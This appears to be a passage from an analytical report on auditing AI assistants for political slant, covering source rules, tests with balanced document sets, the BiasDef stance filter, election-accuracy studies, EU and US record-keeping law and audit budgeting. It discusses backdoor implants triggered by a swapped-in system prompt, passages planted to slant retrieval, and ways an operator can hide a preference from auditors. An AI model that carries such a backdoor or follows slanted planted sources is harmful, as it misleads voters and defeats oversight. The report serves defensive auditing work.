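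Some operators publish source rules in advance. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT would take live U.S. and Brazilian vote counts from the Associated Press, and U.S. registration and voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works. This rule depends on the subject, the country and the date, just as a covert one might. Because it is public, auditors can compare it with the settings and with ChatGPT's actual answers.

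Publishing the sources lets critics object to choices they otherwise wouldn't know about, though it won't end the arguments. The Daily Signal, for example, objects to the left-leaning donors behind groups that Anthropic works with on elections.

Records are of little use if the operator can leave things out of them. Banerjee and Aarne suggest testing data filters by planting harmful samples that the filters should catch. Auditors could test a change history similarly, by having an employee block a harmless site for an hour without telling the people who keep the history. They could then check that the history shows both the block and its removal at the right times.

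Old prompts can also help auditors examine the weights. Banerjee and Aarne warn that an attacker could swap in a system prompt that contains the trigger for a backdoor. Auditors who have an archive of past prompts can run each one on a saved copy of the model to look for such a backdoor.

Journalists and outside researchers usually can't demand any of this. They should start by saving the assistant's answers, its citations and any searches it shows, and noting the date and type of account for each answer.

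### Search off, search on and a balanced set

Once auditors find a slanted answer, they need to know where the slant comes from. They can ask the same model the same questions, with the same system prompt, under three conditions: with search off, with the operator's usual sources, and with documents balanced between the two sides.

Comparing only the first two conditions can be badly misleading. The table uses Kim and colleagues' results, on their scale from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). The figures for balanced documents are estimates from their fitted lines.

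| Condition | Llama 3.1 405B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | −0.81 | 0.00 |
| Documents leaning liberal (−0.43) | −0.47 | −0.02 |
| Balanced documents (0) | −0.04 | 0.02 |

Left-leaning documents moved Llama's answers 0.43 to the left of where balanced documents would have put them. An auditor who only compared its answers with and without documents would wrongly conclude that the sources had pushed it 0.34 to the right, because reading any documents moved Llama towards the middle.

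The balanced set removes this problem. In the formula R_b = s · E_b + L_b + ε, the model's own lean (L_b) and the effect of reading documents at all (ε) are the same in both conditions with documents, so they cancel:

(answers with usual sources) − (answers with balanced sources) = s · E_b

The result is the part of the slant that comes from the sources. It is only −0.04 for Gemma, so slanted sources would barely matter. The subtraction is reliable only if the documents in both sets are about equally relevant and well written, because otherwise ε differs between the sets.

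Testing with search off is useful because any slant that remains must come from the weights or the system prompt. But it doesn't reproduce what most users see. In Anthropic's test of more than 600 questions about the 2026 midterm elections, two Claude models searched the web 92% and 95% of the time.

Deciding what counts as balanced is harder, because equal numbers of documents from each side don't guarantee equally persuasive arguments. Auditors can partly avoid this problem by testing the model with two opposite sets of sources. For example, one set could have four passages supporting carbon limits and one opposing them, and the other could reverse those numbers. If the answers hardly differ, the model isn't following its sources closely. If they differ a lot, the auditors can see which set the operator's usual sources resemble.

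Auditors can compare the suspect model with one from another developer to help determine whether a slant comes from the sources or the weights. They can give both models the usual and the balanced documents, using the same system prompt.

| Where the slant appears | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| In both models, with the usual documents only | The sources |
| In the suspect model only, with both sets | The weights |
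| In the suspect model only, with the usual documents | The sources, in a model that follows them unusually closely, or an implant that reacts to them |
| In both models, with both sets | The system prompt, the wording of the question, or a lean that both models share |

If the models search the live web, auditors should save the queries and documents from one run and replay them to both models. Otherwise they could mistake an ordinary change in the search results for a difference between the models.

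The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI and political persuasion, did something similar at home as a voter. He uploaded an hour-long video of a school board candidates' forum and asked which candidates best matched his values. Rand chose the source himself, so a search supplier had no chance to favour anyone. He also warned that AI tends to mirror its users' biases, so an audit should use neutral questions and accounts with no saved memories about politics.

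Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy AI systems from several developers so that staff can check one against another. This works well for implants, because two developers are unlikely to have planted the same one. But both assistants may rent the same search index, so the check works less well for slanted sources.

### Different accounts, different places and the public product

The tests so far examine an assistant at one moment, with one kind of access. To find a rule that applies only to some users or on some days, auditors have to repeat their questions over weeks, from different accounts and locations.

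When an assistant answers voting questions differently in different places, that doesn't necessarily indicate a slant. States United's *AI and Elections* notes that registration deadlines, postal voting procedures and polling locations vary by state, county and precinct, so two voters in neighbouring counties should get different answers. Auditors can look for a slant by asking national questions, for which the best sources are the same everywhere, or by checking each local answer against official information for that place.

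Auditors should also grade an answer's choice of sources separately from its accuracy. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Of the answers about elections, 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% contained a factual error. If those errors account for all the accuracy failures, more than half of the election answers failed only on bias or sources, and a fact-checker would have passed them. But an investigator can't tell from the combined 90% figure whether the poor choices of source favoured one side.

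A dispute during the 2026 midterm campaign shows why it matters which version of an assistant an auditor tests. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports on 151,872 answers from seven products, with 1,571,181 citations, about ten per answer. The day before the election, NPR covered the findings in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026).

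In October's data, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's story. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong roughly one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. For one congressional district in Michigan, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

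Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface (API) rather than the public product. The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results on the website.

Companies have made this objection before. Fortune (2024) reported that a Meta spokesman called the findings of another election test "meaningless" because they didn't exactly mirror what a person would normally see in a chatbot. The objection has some merit, because Proof News found that one Claude model gave different answers through the API and the chatbot. It also wrote that Anthropic and Meta had both said their chatbots' election safeguards did not extend to their APIs.

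API results matter because other companies build assistants on these models, and those assistants may have no election safeguards. It is a mistake to present an API result as a finding about the public website, or the reverse. If the nonprofit asked the same questions on both at about the same time, comparable results would answer much of Anthropic's objection.

The comparison can also help locate a slant, as it did with the version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses. If the website leans to one side but the same version of the model doesn't elsewhere, the cause is probably a prompt, filter or source rule that the company added to the website.

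None of the errors NPR described amounts to a slant. A wrong deadline harms both parties' supporters unless it appears more often in places that favour one of them. The nonprofit found significant gaps between answers in English and Spanish, which could affect one group of voters more than another even if nobody intended it. With this many answers, researchers could check whether the errors consistently hurt the same side.

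### Filtering sources by stance

Auditors and operators can also measure the documents' slant directly. Wu and Saxena built a defence called BiasDef that uses their stance score to remove planted passages before the model reads them.

BiasDef starts by retrieving four times as many passages as the model will read, for example 20 instead of five. Each passage has a relevance score and a stance score. The program tries different cut-offs on the relevance scale and picks the one where the stances above and below it differ most:

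t* = the value of t that maximises KL(stances below t ‖ stances above t)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two distributions differ. BiasDef discards every passage above the relevance cut-off and gives the model the five most relevant of the rest. The idea is that passages written to rank highly in a search will cluster at the top of the relevance scale and lean the same way.

On the 452 contested questions, BiasDef reduced the shift in answers by a factor of 5.1 for Llama 3, 6.3 for the DeepSeek model and 8.6 for GPT-4.1. On the other two datasets, which had narrower questions, the factors were 2.5 and 4.9. BiasDef removed every planted passage for more than 70% of the questions. With the DeepSeek model, it left about a quarter as much slant as the best of three older methods that reorder passages by perspective.

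The program adds about half a second per question and makes ordinary retrieval worse. With no attack, the share of relevant passages it found fell from 0.64 to 0.56, because it always looks for a cut-off and discards what lies above it. This could do real damage on a subject where the most relevant pages lean one way for good reason. For a question about vaccine safety, the program might discard the official guidance because it scores highest on relevance and differs in stance from less relevant material.

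Wu and Saxena designed the BiasDef filter to counter outsiders who add passages to a collection. These outsiders face a trade-off, because a stronger slant changes the answers more but also makes the passages easier to detect. An operator who removes one side's newspapers adds no passages, so there may be no unusual cluster to find. The operator also decides whether to run the filter. BiasDef is evaluated with the same kind of score it uses to filter, so human judges might see a smaller improvement than the scores show.

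For auditors, the stance score is probably more useful for measuring a source rule than for filtering. They can run a query with and without the operator's domain list and compare the passages that reach the model:

slant added by the rule = (average stance with the rule) − (average stance without it)

If a list of supposedly unreliable sites hardly changes the average over fifty political questions, the operator is probably describing it accurately. If it shifts the average towards one party on nearly all of them, the operator should explain why, although a list can have that effect without anyone intending it.

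### What EU and US law makes companies record

EU law requires developers to disclose more about training than about retrieval. Under the AI Act, developers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025. That summary does not have to include a list of the sites an assistant may search.

The act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and companies to keep the logs for at least six months. An amendment has postponed these duties, which will apply to most such systems from December 2027. A system counts as high-risk if, among other things, its maker intends it to influence how people vote. General assistants have no such declared purpose, and an operator who secretly has that purpose won't declare it.

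The act doesn't name source lists among the things that even high-risk systems must log, but it does require systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features to record which database they checked. A similar rule for assistants would be easy to write.

The Digital Services Act comes closer to what auditors need. It applies to the platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess every year how their algorithms could harm elections and public debate, pay for an independent audit, and keep the supporting documents for at least three years. A rule that changed which sources an assistant uses to answer election questions ought to appear in such an assessment. But X left Grok out of its reports, so auditors can rely on the duty only if it is enforced.

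The United States has no general federal law that makes operators keep or publish their source rules. The closest thing is a 2025 executive order that bars federal agencies from buying models that fail a test of "ideological neutrality", as The New Republic notes. The order lets suppliers meet its transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations, but a supplier could disclose all of these without mentioning a domain list. Since January 2026, a California law has made developers publish a summary of the data they used to train generative AI, but it doesn't cover the sources an assistant consults after training.

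The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims, so an operator that advertises balanced answers while hiding a partisan source list risks legal action. That risk may deter some operators, but it doesn't oblige anyone to keep the evidence.

A buyer can ask for more than the law requires. A health service that rents an assistant could use its contract to require the supplier to keep every version of the prompt and source rules, give notice of changes, and let auditors rerun old questions with old settings. Most of this costs little because text files take up little space. Keeping the retrieved documents costs more and raises privacy problems, since the queries can reveal what patients asked.

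### A budget with invented numbers

An organisation that can afford only one kind of audit can compare them with a simple formula:

value of a check = likelihood of an attack × harm it would do × share of the loss the check prevents

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that someone slants the sources this year and a 1% chance that someone puts an implant in the weights, which would do 50 times as much harm. Suppose also that source checks would prevent 60% of the loss from slanted sources, and weight checks would prevent 10% of the loss from an implant.

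| | Likelihood | Harm | Share prevented | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source checks | 10% | 1 | 60% | 0.06 |
| Weight checks | 1% | 50 | 10% | 0.05 |
| Weight checks, if an implant does twice the harm | 1% | 100 | 10% | 0.10 |
| Weight checks, if they work twice as well | 1% | 50 | 20% | 0.10 |

Source checks come out narrowly ahead in the first comparison, but weight checks come out ahead if an implant would do more than 60 times the harm of slanted sources. Nobody can estimate that ratio to within a factor of two, so the formula can't settle by itself which check should come first. The share that weight checks prevent is almost as uncertain, since auditors in published exercises found many of the implants they looked for but missed most of the narrow loyalties.

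The formula also leaves out cost. If source checks cost $20,000 and weight checks cost $200,000, source checks are worth 0.003 per thousand dollars and weight checks only 0.0005, even if an implant does twice as much harm as slanted sources. This is the main reason to do the source checks first, but it's a poor reason to skip the weight checks, because the two address different risks and completing one hardly reduces the value of the other.

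The right numbers depend on what the assistant does. If a town council rents a model that only answers questions about benefits, an implant could do little more harm than slanted documents could. The harm ratio might then be 2 instead of 50, and the council should put nearly all its auditing effort into its sources. A bank whose AI agents write security software should start with the weights, because an implant could leave security holes in every program the agents write, while slanted news articles would hardly affect that work.

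### Where blocked actors go next

Stricter checks on one method may push actors towards the other. Suppose that source checks work by deterring 60% of the actors who would have slanted sources. That removes 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06 attacks a year, each with a harm of 1. If a share d of the deterred actors put an implant in the weights instead, and each implant does harm H, the new loss is

0.06 × d × H

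This cancels the whole benefit when d × H = 1. With H at 50, it would take only one deterred actor in 50.

In practice the danger is probably much smaller. The figure of 50 stands for something like sabotage or a lasting loyalty, which someone who wanted to soften a few answers before an election would have no use for. Training a mild slant into the weights might have a harm of 2, because the slant would last longer, and half of all deterred actors would then have to switch to altering weights to cancel the benefit of source checks. Most can't switch, because commercial promoters and foreign propagandists who work through web pages have little control over training, and most operators that rent a model can't alter its weights. The risk is greatest at companies that both train the model and run the assistant, so a regulator that tightens source checks there should examine the training records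 too.

Displacement in the other direction, from altered weights to slanted sources, does less damage. With the numbers above, weight checks prevent 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001 attacks a year, each with a harm of 50, for a benefit of 0.05. If all of those attackers turned to slanted sources, the added harm would be 0.001. A foreign intelligence service that wanted faulty software wouldn't switch, because slanted sources can't produce it.

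An operator who knows that auditors read its domain list can move the same preference elsewhere, most likely to another source rule such as the ranking settings, a contract with a publisher or the system prompt. The change might take an afternoon. Auditors can catch a preference in the ranking settings or a contract by comparing the documents that reach the model with the results of an ordinary search for the same query. A preference in the system prompt can leave the documents unchanged, so auditors have to read the prompt itself.
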